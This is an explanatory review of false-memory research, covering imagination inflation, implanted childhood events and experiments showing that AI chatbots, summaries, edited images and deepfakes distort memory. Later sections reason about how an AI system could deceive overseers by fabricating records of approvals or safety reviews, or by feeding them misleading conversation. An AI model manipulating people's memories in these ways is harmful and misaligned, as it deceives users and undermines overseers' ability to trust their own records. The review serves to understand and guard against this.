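Pezdek and Eddy repeated the 1996 experiment, with some changes, on 43 students and 32 older adults. Low first ratings went up and high ones went down, whether or not people had imagined the events. They argued that a real effect of imagining should raise the ratings of imagined events by more than would be expected from the control events, should raise high ratings as well as low ones, and should be larger in older adults, who are worse at distinguishing what they imagined from what they saw. They found none of these patterns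 in their analysis.

Garry and four colleagues replied that regression does occur, and that this is why the experiments include events that people do not imagine. Regression raises low ratings for both imagined and unimagined events, so the evidence that imagining has an effect is the extra rise for imagined events. The table also shows that high ratings can fall even when imagining has a real effect. If imagining adds half a point to everyone's answer, people who start at 4 still end up lower on average.

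Garry and colleagues also challenged Pezdek and Eddy's statistics. Pezdek and Eddy had used the control events to predict how far ratings would rise through regression to the mean alone, then checked whether ratings of the imagined events rose further. Garry and colleagues argued that this method cannot detect an effect that raises everyone's rating equally. Averages can also hide an effect on a minority, because most ratings do not change. They compared this to testing a hand cream that makes a few users' wrists swell, where researchers would learn little about the allergic reaction from the average wrist size.

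They pointed out that judgments of familiarity hold up well in later life, so no age difference should appear if familiarity causes imagination inflation. One of the events, finding a ten-dollar bill in a parking lot, was also a poor choice for older people. For them it would have happened around 1933, when cars were scarce and the bill was worth nearly $120 in 2000 dollars.

The reply answers the general objection, since a control group is the right way to guard against regression to the mean. Pezdek and Eddy's own data also resemble the original result. Among events with low first ratings, ratings rose for 39% of the events people imagined and 25% of the others. But the 1996 experiment was weak evidence by itself. When events with high first ratings are included, ratings rose for 42 of 152 imagined events and 38 of 152 others, a gap of less than three percentage points. Garry and colleagues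 conceded that their study, like the others, needed better measures and a larger effect.

Later research gives firmer evidence that imagining a childhood event can raise belief that it happened. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* found 17 valid tests of this effect, of which 11 were significant. In the nine datasets that had a significant effect and reported the averages, belief in the control events rose in five and fell in four. If regression to the mean explained most of the effect, belief in the control events should have risen more consistently.

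In Dudek and Polczyk's Registered Report, 279 people each imagined three events picked at random from a set of six. On average, ratings rose by 0.74 points for the imagined events and 0.18 for the others. Regression to the mean should have had little influence on these averages, because the researchers chose the six events in advance and analysed all of the ratings. The effect therefore looks real, but it is about half a point on an eight-point scale.

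The researchers mainly tested whether people who distrust their own memory are more susceptible, and they found no evidence of this. Absorption, dissociation and vivid imagery did not affect the results either. But in other research that Loftus and colleagues review, people high in absorption were more prone to imagination inflation, so the role of personality remains uncertain.

Imagining an event might also raise confidence that it happened by bringing back a true memory. Mazzoni and Memon tested this in *Imagination can create false autobiographical memories* with a medical procedure that doctors in the participants' country did not use, taking a skin sample from the little finger. Some participants imagined this procedure and read about having a milk tooth extracted, a common event, while the others did the reverse. Imagining increased belief and reported memories for both events, so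 recovered memories cannot explain the whole effect. But belief in the skin sample rose by less than half a point.

### Plausible events and odd ones

It is unclear how far plausibility limits imagination inflation. Pezdek and colleagues (2006) found that imagining a childhood event increased students' belief that it had happened if the event was plausible, but not if it was implausible. Sharman and Scoboria (2009) then reported inflation for events of both moderate and low plausibility. Pezdek and Blandón-Gitlin (2011), in *Imagining implausible events does not lead to false autobiographical memories*, rejected this conclusion and objected to the methods and definitions behind it. They said that Sharman and Scoboria had not defined plausibility independently of the rating changes it was supposed to explain.

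An imagined event is probably more likely to seem remembered if it fits what the person knows about the occasion. Even sitting on dice is quite plausible in an experiment where people have been doing odd things on request, so false memories of such bizarre actions don't show that plausibility hardly matters.

Moldoveanu, Shahvaroughi and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Plausibility and Suggested Event Frequency*, told 103 people that they had earlier reported a childhood event which they had actually denied, either losing a toy (more plausible) or almost drowning in the ocean (less plausible). When people were told the event had happened once, 52% of those given the lost toy came to believe it, compared with 10% of those given the near-drowning, according to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*. The difference was not significant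 when they were told it had happened repeatedly. Imagining the event afterwards had no significant effect on belief.

This is weak evidence against imagination inflation, because the groups had only 22 to 30 people and the suggestion had already influenced them before they imagined anything. The lost toy is also a poor test of false belief, because many children lose toys and some participants may have correctly concluded that it had happened to them.

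### Belief or memory

The 1996 questionnaire measured people's belief that an event had happened. Garry and colleagues have argued that a higher rating does not show that a memory was implanted, since it may mean only that the person now finds the event plausible.

In 13 of the 14 datasets for which the systematic review could compare average belief ratings before and after imagining, the average rose by one point or less and stayed in the lower half of the scale. Most participants therefore still tended to think the event had not happened, though less firmly than before.

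The exception is a study by Sharman and Barnier, in which belief in imagined events rose from about 2 to 5.5. Belief in events that participants had not imagined also rose, by about two points. The study included ordinary events, such as giving someone a gift for no special reason, which the review suggests may have reminded people of something real.

Researchers have less often asked about recollection separately. Two studies found that imagining an event also raised ratings of memory for it, but neither reported how many people had a clear and complete memory. A third study did not find this increase. The laboratory studies of actions provide better evidence of false memory, because participants reported performing a particular action that the researchers knew they had not performed.

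### When the picture comes from outside

A generated immersive experience shows people what they would otherwise have to imagine. If imagining an event makes it seem remembered because the event becomes more familiar, seeing it may have much the same effect, since a scene can also make an event come to mind more easily.

If source confusion causes imagination inflation, a generated scene could have a stronger effect than imagining. The scene may be richer in sights and sounds than most mental images. It also takes little effort to watch, and people use the effort of imagining as a clue that a memory came from their imagination. The systematic review suggests that awareness of this effort may be one reason imagination inflation is usually small. However, someone who remembers putting on the headset or seeing the edge of the screen can use that to identify the source of the memory.

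Some evidence suggests that the mental picture can come from outside a person's own imagination. Dudek and Polczyk mention observation inflation, in which people who watch someone else perform an action later remember doing it themselves.

People can also confuse imagination with perception in the moment. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) asked more than 600 people to imagine patterns of black and white lines while looking at a screen, then gradually faded in a real pattern without telling them. Many thought their imagination had become more vivid. People who imagined more vividly were also more likely to report a real pattern when there was none. Dijkstra and Fleming propose that the brain treats a signal as real once it is strong enough, and warn that virtual reality could produce signals that strong.

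Their participants, however, were judging faint lines as they looked at them, not remembering a scene weeks later. The most direct test for memory is to have some people imagine an event and others experience a simulation of it, then later ask both groups whether it really happened. Researchers have done this with children in virtual reality.

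## How whole events are implanted, and how often

Imagining an unlikely childhood event usually makes people only slightly surer that it happened. To implant a memory of a whole event, researchers add a detailed story, a source the person trusts and several interviews. They developed this method during the "memory wars" of the 1990s, when psychologists argued over whether some therapists were leading clients to remember childhood abuse that never happened. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell (1995) tested whether suggestion could create a memory of an entire event. They chose a mild event, getting lost in a shopping mall at about age five.

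### Lost in the mall

Loftus and Pickrell gave 24 people four short stories about their own childhood and said that an older relative had supplied them. Three were true, but the researchers had made up the fourth, about getting lost in a mall. Participants wrote down what they remembered of each event in a booklet, then discussed the events in two interviews. By the end, six of the 24 (25%) remembered the invented event fully or in part. Loftus and Pickrell presented this as proof that implantation is possible, not as a measure of how common it is. With so few people, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 47%.

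Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people, after publishing their analysis plan. First, a parent or another older relative of each participant described three real events from the participant's childhood and answered questions about ordinary shopping trips, such as where the family shopped when the child was about five and who usually came along. The relative also said whether the child had ever got lost in a shopping centre. The researchers dropped 63 people whose relatives thought this might have happened.

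The researchers used these answers to write a story for each remaining participant. In one, a five-year-old runs ahead to the sweets aisle of a named supermarket in a named town, cannot find their mother, and cries until an elderly lady helps. Each participant read their story in an online survey, as the third of four, believing that all four came from their relative, and wrote down whatever they remembered. One to two weeks later, a researcher who did not know the participant interviewed them by video for 20 to 30 minutes. A second interview followed after another week or two. The interviewers were friendly but persistent, and encouraged people to imagine and speculate with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".

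The share of participants who described some memory of getting lost rose from 15% after the survey to 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second. In the second interview, one participant who had remembered nothing in the first recalled running down some stairs into a shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. Murphy and colleagues think imagination inflation may explain the rise. Loftus and Pickrell found no such rise between sessions, perhaps because their interviewers did less to encourage imagining. The gap between Loftus and Pickrell's 25% and the later study's 35% could easily be due to chance, because the original sample was small.

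Of the 43 people who had a false memory by the second interview, 33 remembered only parts of the event and ten remembered it substantially. On average, the 43 rated the false event's clarity at 3.2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.1 for the true events. When the researchers revealed that one of the four stories was fake, 85% of all participants identified it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This may have been easier because many of the true stories were family favourites that participants knew well.

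Some participants may really have got lost. About a third of the people who began the study had a relative who thought they had. This suggests that the experience is common and that other relatives may have forgotten it. Murphy and colleagues looked for people who reported the memory from the survey onwards and still claimed it after being told the story was made up. They found three, and leaving them out lowers the rate only to 33%. But this check would miss anyone who had forgotten a real episode until the interviews brought it back.

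Murphy and colleagues also asked 1,006 members of the public to read extracts from the second interviews as if they were jurors. The readers did not know that some of the events were invented. When the participant claimed to remember getting lost, 70% of readers believed it had happened, and 58% believed it even when the participant neither remembered nor believed it. Anyone who reconstructs an incident from interviews faces a similar problem, although investigators can ask questions and look for other evidence. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, object that real jurors, unlike these readers, hear cross-examination and instructions on credibility.

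### False evidence about oneself

Other researchers have replaced the relative's story with fabricated evidence. In 2002 Kimberley Wade and three colleagues pasted a childhood photograph of each of their 20 participants into a picture of a hot-air balloon ride. The participants' families had confirmed that the ride never happened. Over three interviews, participants looked at this picture and three real family photographs, and tried to picture themselves back at any event they could not remember. About half came to report remembering the ride, as Loftus and colleagues recount, four of them clearly and six partially.

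None of them remembered the ride when they first saw the picture. Most of what they eventually described was not visible in it, so they were not just describing the photograph. One participant worked out a date, a price and a place for the ride, and decided their mother must have been on the ground taking the picture. Participants with clear memories of the ride were on average 67% confident that it had happened, compared with 91% for the genuine events they recalled.

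Nash and Wade (2009) had participants play a simple card game, then showed them doctored footage that suggested they had cheated. Many came to believe they had, and some signed false statements and added invented details. But Nash and Wade did not measure memory directly, so the experiment shows false belief and a willingness to confess, but may not show false memory. In later experiments with explicit memory measures, doctored videos distorted both belief and memory. According to Loftus and colleagues, the effect on memory was largest when the footage combined familiar elements, such as the participant's own likeness, with plausible but invented actions.

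These video experiments are closer to an overseer's situation than the childhood studies are. Like the participants, an engineer who sees a convincing recording of an approval they never gave would have to judge what they had recently done. The card players, however, had no independent record to consult.

Otgaar and colleagues (2022) implanted false memories without a relative's help or doctored media, by altering the record of people's own answers. In their method, called blind implantation, people marked which childhood events on a list they had experienced. Those who said they had never lost their swimming trunks later received a list of events they had supposedly marked, which included losing the trunks. They then rated how strongly they believed and remembered each event, and described it. Between 9% and 30% falsely remembered losing the trunks.

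### Why the rates depend on who counts

Researchers cannot observe a memory directly, so in most implantation studies judges read transcripts of what participants said and decide whether each person remembers the event, only accepts that it happened, or rejects it. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, note that published rates among healthy young adults run from 0% to 65%. The events and the interviewers account for some of this spread. In the study that found 0%, the suggested event was an unlikely one, an enema, and the interviewers were siblings instead of trained researchers. Definitions of a false memory also varied. Some researchers required only that participants say they remembered the event, while others required details beyond those in the suggestion or a minimum score on a rating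 scale.

Shaw and Porter (2015) reported an unusually high rate of false memories, 70%. They told 30 young adults that as teenagers they had committed a crime that brought them into contact with the police, and classified 21 of them as having false memories of it. To qualify, a person had to give at least ten details, including some that the interviewer had not supplied, and say at the end that they had believed the event was real and that they had forgotten it.

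Someone who accepts the story and guesses fluently at what must have happened can satisfy those rules. Wade, Garry and Pezdek, in *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, had two new judges recode the transcripts. Under Shaw and Porter's rules, the judges also arrived at 70%. Under Scoboria and colleagues' scheme, which separates remembering from accepting, 26% had false memories and 43% had accepted the event without remembering it. A third scheme gave 30% and 43%. Most of the people counted in the original 70% therefore had something closer to a false belief.

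Wade and colleagues then asked more than 300 online workers how confident they were that the person in each transcript was remembering. All of the transcripts had counted as false memories under Shaw and Porter's rules. For transcripts that were also classed as memories under the stricter coding, average confidence was 66 out of 100 in one experiment and 52 in another. For those classed only as beliefs, the averages were 17 and 22. The workers' ratings thus fit the stricter definition better. Shaw responded that participants are in the best position to say whether they remember something, and Murphy and colleagues later adopted this idea by asking participants themselves.

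To compare studies on one scale, Scoboria and colleagues recoded 423 transcripts from eight of them. They looked for seven features:

- statements of remembering
- acceptance of the suggestion
- details beyond the suggestion
- mental images
- a coherent account
- emotion
- the absence of any rejection

Of the reports, 30.4% were classified as false memories, and another 23% of participants had accepted the event to some degree. These are the best available estimates of what these procedures achieve. They do not measure how often people form such memories in daily life, where few face so much deliberate persuasion.

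The rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included personal details, participants practised imagining the event, and there was no photograph depicting it. Doctored pictures seem unnecessary and may even make a false memory less likely. A photograph contains many details, any of which can reveal that it is fake, for instance if someone recognises their father's pose from another picture. A written story leaves people to supply their own details, which are less likely to conflict with what they know. A generated scene would contain far more detail than a photograph, giving people more chances to notice a mistake unless its maker knew enough about them to get the details right.

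### Did anyone remember being lost?

Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin, who wrote the systematic review of false childhood memories discussed earlier, reanalysed the transcripts that Murphy and colleagues made public. They describe the results in *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, published in Scientific American. They divided the story into six core details: the person was about five, was lost for an extended period, cried, was rescued by an older woman, returned to the family, and was in the shopping place the researchers had named.

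None of the participants remembered all six core details. People with a "full" false memory recalled fewer than three on average, and those with a "partial" one recalled about one. Being lost is the central event of the story, yet 20% of the "full" group and 60% of the "partial" group did not explicitly remember it. *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory*, a statement from Andrews's university, Royal Holloway, reports that 30% of those judged to have a false memory recalled no core detail with any confidence.

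About half of the people with supposed false memories also described a real experience of getting lost or something similar. Andrews and Brewin say that these participants clearly distinguished the real experience from the suggested event. One said that getting lost in the shop had been "a regular occurrence" but did not remember the occasion in the story. Andrews and Brewin concluded that only five of the 123 participants (4%) could reasonably be said to have a false memory. They argue that lawyers and expert witnesses have used inflated figures to cast doubt on people who report abuse.

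In a 2025 reply, *Still Lost in the Mall*, Wade and colleagues argue that because memory is reconstructive, we should expect false memories to contain remnants of real ones, along with general knowledge and speculation. They add that even a low rate can matter in practice. Loftus and colleagues summarise another reply, Murphy and Greene's *Who Got Lost in the Mall?* (2025), as arguing that people build a false memory by merging pieces of their past into something new, so finding real pieces in it does not make it true.

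This is a good answer for some participants. A person who was once lost in a different shop, and now remembers that fear as part of the suggested trip, has a false memory made largely of real material. The answer fails for a person who mentions the other shop to say it was a different occasion. But someone can keep a real episode separate and still form a false memory of the suggested one, so excluding everyone with a similar experience probably removes some false memories along with the misclassified cases.

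Requiring participants to recall the core details raises a similar difficulty, since true memories are often incomplete too. In the second interview, nearly a third of participants' true memories were only partial, compared with more than three-quarters of their false memories.

The same 123 people yield very different rates depending on what counts:

| What counts | People | Share of 123 |
|---|---|---|
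| Participant says they remember the event, or believe it happened | 81 | 66% |
| Judges find a full or partial memory | 43 | 35% |
| Participant says they remember the event | 17 | 14% |
| Judges find a full memory | 10 | 8% |
| Participant passes Andrews and Brewin's criteria | 5 | 4% |

Neither set of judges was very consistent. Kappa, a statistic for agreement between judges, is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Szojka and colleagues point out that the usual standard is 0.7 or 0.8, whereas kappa was as low as 0.60 for Murphy and colleagues and 0.49 for Andrews and Brewin. This is a reason to give more weight to what participants said about their own memories. By that measure, 14% came to remember an event that a relative was confident had not occurred, or about 12% without the three people who may really have been lost. Some participants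 may have misdescribed their memories or said yes to please the interviewer.

Another 52% believed that they had been lost but did not remember it. For many purposes, such beliefs matter as much as false memories. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which people who came to believe they had once had a good or bad experience with a food changed what they intended to eat, whether or not they remembered the experience.

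### What implantation required, and what software could supply

Szojka and colleagues stress that implanting a memory takes considerable work. Researchers supply a coherent story, attribute it to someone the participant trusts, place it among true events and repeatedly ask the participant to recall it. Wade and colleagues counter that real situations can contain suggestive influences that the laboratory lacks. The two groups were arguing about testimony on abuse, where children's reluctance to speak and the scrutiny of courts also affect the outcome. We can only infer how much of the work of implanting a memory an AI could do, because in these studies people designed the suggestions and conducted the interviews.

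Scoboria and colleagues suggest that people accept imagined details as memories more readily when they think a family member has vouched for the event. Participants also had no reason to suspect their relatives of deceiving them. Software lacks a parent's authority, and an overseer trained to distrust an AI system may resist its claims. But software can present a claim as coming from a colleague, and blind implantation worked with only a false record of the person's own answers. An AI system that keeps meeting notes or a history of a user's decisions could produce such a record, by error or by design.

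In the mall studies, a relative filled in a questionnaire about where the family shopped and who went along. An assistant with access to someone's messages, photographs and calendar would have more personal details to draw on, without anyone asking the family. It could also check an invented event against where the person had really been, whereas the psychologists could only ask a relative.

Plausible events are easier to implant than unlikely ones, and language models can easily write a short story about an ordinary mishap. False supporting evidence can help implant unlikely events. In an experiment by Braun and colleagues, 16% of participants who had seen a doctored Disney advertisement remembered shaking hands with Bugs Bunny at Disneyland, which could not have happened because he is a Warner Bros. character. Otgaar and colleagues gave children a fake newspaper article about UFO abductions,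 and 39% then described details of their own abduction. Image and text generators make this kind of evidence easy to produce.

The age of the supposed memory is a more serious limit. Strange and colleagues found it easier to implant a false event from age two than one from age ten. A false memory of a safety review last month should be harder still to implant, because the overseer can compare it with much of what really happened that month. Changing a detail of a real review would probably be easier than implanting one that never took place.

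**Repeated sessions.** The interviews in the Irish study took eight student researchers, and the project ran for much of an academic year. A chatbot could hold the same conversations with thousands of people. A machine could already deliver the opening survey, which was only text on a screen. After that survey, 18 people reported a memory of the event, but at the end of the study ten of them said they did not remember it.

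Most of the increase came later, when a friendly person on a video call kept asking for more. Implantation studies have not separated the effect of that person from the effect of spending more time imagining the event. A persistent chatbot might do almost as well if the imagining is what matters, but much worse if people were mainly responding to another person's expectations. Researchers have begun to test chatbots as interviewers, though mostly on witnesses' memories of something they had just seen.

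## What AI-made images, videos, chatbots and summaries do to memory

Most researchers who test AI-made content reuse the design of the misinformation experiments, with an AI supplying the false information after the event. This has ranged from an interviewer's questions to a video. The false information mostly changes details of something real, so these experiments test whether AI can do what leading questions did in the 1970s. They provide little evidence on whether AI could implant a memory of a whole event over several interviews.

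### Chatbots as interviewers

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, simulated a witness interview. They showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups. One group filled in a survey about the robbery, another answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and a third talked to a chatbot built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which could respond to what each person typed. The control group had no interview.

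Five of the questions were misleading. MIT Media Lab's *AI Doesn't Just Lie, It Can Make You Believe It*, a newspaper column about the research, gives the example of a question about whether there was a security camera near where the robbers parked their car. The robbers had no car. Someone thinking hard about the camera may not notice this error, much as students in 1978 failed to notice that a question mentioned the wrong traffic sign while they worked out whether another car had overtaken the Datsun.

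The language-model chatbot misled people on 36.4% of these questions, or just under two of the five per person. The chatbot group formed more than three times as many false memories as controls and 1.7 times as many as the survey group, which implies that the survey group formed about one each. A week later, the chatbot group had as many false memories as before and was still more confident in them than controls were in theirs.

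The survey also asked misleading questions, so the chatbot's larger effect probably came from its replies to people's answers. Chan and colleagues had set it to agree with those answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who accepted the car would then read a reply, apparently from an investigator, that treated the car as a fact. Repeating a false detail strengthens the misinformation effect, and agreement from someone who seems to know the case may strengthen it too. A chatbot instructed to question people neutrally might do no more harm than a form.

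The false memories lasted a week, so politeness towards the interviewer is a poor explanation for them, although some people may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

None of the four groups spoke to a human interviewer, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot misleads people more than a human asking the same questions would. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that offers a little evidence. A social robot gave people wrong words before a recognition test, and 77% of those words later appeared as errors in their memories, an influence comparable to a human's. A robot in the room is different from text on a screen, but the result counts against the idea that people discount a suggestion because it comes from a machine.

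Chan and colleagues also found that people were especially easy to mislead if they were less familiar with chatbots but more familiar with AI technology in general, or if they were interested in crime investigations. With about 50 people in each group, such patterns often fail to replicate.

### Falsehoods in ordinary conversation

More people discuss the news with a chatbot than sit through an interview full of leading questions. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people articles to read on a British shoplifting case, the effect of funding on drug development, and Thai politics after the 2023 election. They then divided the readers into five groups. The control group did nothing further. The other four read an honest or misleading AI-generated summary, or discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot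 inserted small falsehoods into an otherwise normal conversation.

People who talked to the misleading chatbot formed 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group. Those who read the misleading summary formed slightly more than the control group, but PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that the difference was too small to rule out chance. The misleading chatbot also made people less confident in their accurate memories.

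Each group had only about 36 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and its result for summaries is weak evidence that misleading summaries are harmless. The larger effect of conversation might come from the back-and-forth itself, or from something simpler, such as people spending longer on the subject or reading a false point more than once.

People here had to remember an article, and the falsehoods also reached them as text about the same subject. Source monitoring is difficult in such a case because a sentence from the article and a sentence from the chatbot seem much alike in memory. Pataranutaporn concluded from this in the newspaper column that a propagandist need not build a fake version of a newspaper's website if people can be persuaded that they once read the story there.

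People can also misremember what an AI contributed when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people in the United States and Britain came up with ideas and wrote them up, sometimes alone and sometimes with AI. Later, the researchers showed them the finished solutions and asked whether they remembered working on each one, whether the idea was theirs alone, and whether they had written the text alone. People misremembered which ideas and which texts they had produced with AI. This is purely source confusion, since they may remember the solution itself perfectly well.

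In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had people watch a short robbery video and then write witness statements with either a default or a guided GPT assistant. Such an assistant could put its own wording into the record even if the witness's memory stayed intact, and the witness might later reread the statement as a reminder of what happened.

### Summaries of what people saw

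Companies sell AI summaries of meetings and news alerts as memory aids, and police officers in several American states file reports that software drafted from body-camera audio. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) measured how accurate such summaries are, then tested how an inaccurate one affects someone who saw the event.

For both parts they used two 25-second clips, animated in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A red car reaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The clips are nearly identical, but one has a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield sign. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes how the researchers gave each clip five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Their prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words,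 with no speculation.

All 20 summaries contained mistakes, between seven and 21 each.

| Fault | Summaries with it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The collision is missing | 19 |
| At least one minor inaccuracy | 18 |
| At least one critical inaccuracy | 13 |
| Added material that was not in the clip | 12 |

On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. Some described extra vehicles and pedestrians. One described the pedestrian as shifting position slightly without entering the road.

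These rates will not hold for long, or for every task, because they come from one prompt and two very short clips, and both companies now offer stronger models. Requiring at least 300 words about 25 seconds of film may also have encouraged padding. But the audit shows that widely available tools could miss the main event of a simple scene and still produce a fluent account of it.

In the second part, people watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it and then answer 12 two-choice questions. The critical question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. The researchers analysed 328 of the 331 people who finished. Those who had read an accurate summary chose the right sign 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one. These figures are close to the 75% and 41% that Loftus and colleagues found in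 1978 with slides and a questionnaire.

The researchers also told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), this did not affect how often people accepted the false detail, and neither did their trust in AI or their familiarity with it. This is plausible, because a reader who knows that an AI wrote the text still can't tell which sentence is wrong.

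SmarterArticles takes the experiment as evidence that participants swapped one detail of the video for another, because 96.6% of them correctly remembered whether it was day or night. But the light is visible throughout the clip, while a road sign is small and many people may never have noticed it.

McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection applies here too, since adoption could explain the scores without any change in memory. Suppose a share *p* of people still remember the sign when they return, a share *a* of the rest accept whatever the summary mentions, and the others guess. Readers of the misleading summary would then score *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)/2, and readers of the accurate one *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + *a*)/2. These formulas give exactly the observed scores if 28% of people remember the sign and 54% of the others accept the summary's version. But two unknowns can be made to fit most pairs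 of scores, so this fit doesn't prove that adoption explains everything.

The 39-point gap between the two groups also overstates the harm because, as in the 1978 experiment, the accurate account reminded people of the right sign. Measuring the harm alone would have required a third group whose summary did not mention the sign.

The two parts of the study also match less closely than the headlines suggested. The researchers made the misleading summaries by editing AI text, replacing sentences about the right sign with AI-written sentences about the wrong one. They therefore tested the effect of a wrong detail, while the models' most serious error was leaving something out. Someone who watched a car hit a pedestrian would probably notice if the summary left that out. A wrong road sign is less important but easier to miss, so it may be the more dangerous error.

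*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic document, an AI-generated police report. In the experiment, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, the police report about it. Spearing and colleagues told a conference in May 2026 that errors in the report distorted both people's memory of the incident and their perception of it. The participants never saw the incident, so they were more like supervisors or prosecutors, who know a case from documents, than witnesses. The study also suggests that small groups partly explain the weak result for misleading summaries in *Slip Through the Chat*.

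### Edited photographs and videos made from them

Many phones now alter photographs with little input from their owners. Google's "Best Take" combines the best parts of several shots, and other tools remove unwanted people from the background. Someone looking through an album later may therefore see a scene that never happened exactly as shown.

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested what such changes do to memory. They showed 200 people 24 images from daily life, news and documentaries. After an unrelated task, each person saw a second set of visuals, which depended on their group of 50:

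- the original images again (the control group)
- AI-edited versions of the images
- AI-generated videos made from the original images
- AI-generated videos made from the edited images

The edits added, removed or changed people, objects or surroundings. One increased the military presence in a scene, and another removed visible effects of climate change. The researchers then tested people's memory of the original images and asked how confident they were.

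People who saw the edited still images reported 1.67 times as many false memories as controls. Those who saw videos made from edited images reported 2.05 times as many, and were 1.19 times as confident in them. Edits to the people in the pictures produced the most false memories. In the video group, 45.3% of the memories reported for these pictures were false. Edits to the surroundings produced the largest increase over controls, at 2.2 times. Age made a small difference to susceptibility, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues found no significant link with the other traits they examined, including scepticism and familiarity with AI filters.

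This experiment has the same weakness as the test of summaries. The controls saw the true images a second time, so the ratios compare people who received false information with people who received a correct reminder. A control group that saw nothing in between would have been a fairer baseline, and the ratios would probably have been smaller.

It is also a test of memory for pictures. The participants had not been present at any of the scenes, and the altered images were easy to confuse with the originals because both were pictures. Someone who had been at a protest could compare an edited photograph of the crowd with other memories, such as the noise and the walk home.

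### Whether richer media distort memory more

Experiments that compare media give mixed support to the idea that videos distort memory more than photographs, and photographs more than words. One might expect this pattern because people treat sensory detail as a sign that a memory is real. If it held generally, generated immersive experiences would be especially dangerous.

*Synthetic Human Memories* supports the rule, since its videos of edited images produced about a quarter more false memories than the edited images alone. That difference is smaller than the one between edited images and controls, and with 50 people in each group it is less certain. A 2010 experiment by Wade and colleagues also supports the rule. They showed people doctored footage of a fellow participant cheating at a gambling task and asked them to sign a statement that they had witnessed it. People who saw the footage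 were three times as likely to sign as people who were only told it existed.

Experiments with deepfakes, videos in which AI has put one person's face or voice onto another, suggest otherwise. In 2021, Gillian Murphy, who also led the Irish mall study, and a colleague named Flynn showed people fabricated news stories as deepfakes, as text or as text with a photograph. Many people reported false memories of the events, but the deepfakes did not reliably produce more of them than the simpler versions.

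*Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) used invented film remakes. The researchers told 436 people that they were collecting opinions on recent remakes, and showed each person six, two of which did not exist. The study had four invented remakes in all, including a version of *The Matrix* with Will Smith and one of *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. Every film came with a short text description, and three of the six also had a clip. For the fake films, the clip was a deepfake that enthusiasts had posted online.

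On average, 49% of people falsely remembered the invented remakes, and the clips made no difference.

| Invented remake | Falsely remembered, with deepfake clip | Falsely remembered, text only |
|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel* | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 42% | 44% |
| *The Shining* | 40% | 39% |
| *The Matrix* | 39% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants later rated how convincing the deepfakes were, from about 50 to 72 out of 100, so poor quality may have weakened the effect of some, and today's video models would do better. But the *Indiana Jones* clip was the most convincing of the four, and it added nothing either.

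The scoring should have favoured the clips, because it counted people as remembering a film if they said they had seen all of it, seen clips or trailers, or only heard of it. Someone who had just watched a deepfake could truthfully say they had seen a clip. Even so, the videos did no better than two sentences of text.

In 2005 Maryanne Garry and Kimberley Wade returned to the false childhood balloon ride and gave people either a doctored photograph of it or a short written account. The written account produced more false memories, which agrees with the pooled analysis by Scoboria and colleagues.

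These results conflict less than they seem to, because people did different tasks in the experiments. Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked people about the contents of a picture they had recently seen, and a new picture directly supplies a competing answer. A sentence such as "there were soldiers in the street" might have worked as well, but no group in the study read a description instead. The study therefore shows that movement may add to the effect of a still image, but not whether pictures affect memory more than words do.

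The balloon ride was supposed to be from people's own lives, so to remember it they had to build an experience, including their feelings, their companions and their reason for being there. The details in a photograph can interfere with this, and a video has even more details.

Vivid evidence may matter most when people have a reason to resist a suggestion, and little when the suggestion is already believable, though no single experiment has tested this. Studios remake films all the time, so people needed no proof that a remake existed. They only had to find the claim familiar, and a description can make it familiar as easily as a clip can. In the gambling experiment, people were accusing someone of cheating they had not seen, so they had a reason for doubt that footage could overcome and a report of footage could not.

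The truth ratings in *Face/Off* offer some support. The researchers told people that some films might be fake, then asked them to rate how likely each was to be real, from 0 to 100. After this warning, clips raised the average rating of the real films from 62 to 71, but deepfakes did not raise the rating of the fake ones, which averaged 30 with text and 29 with a deepfake.

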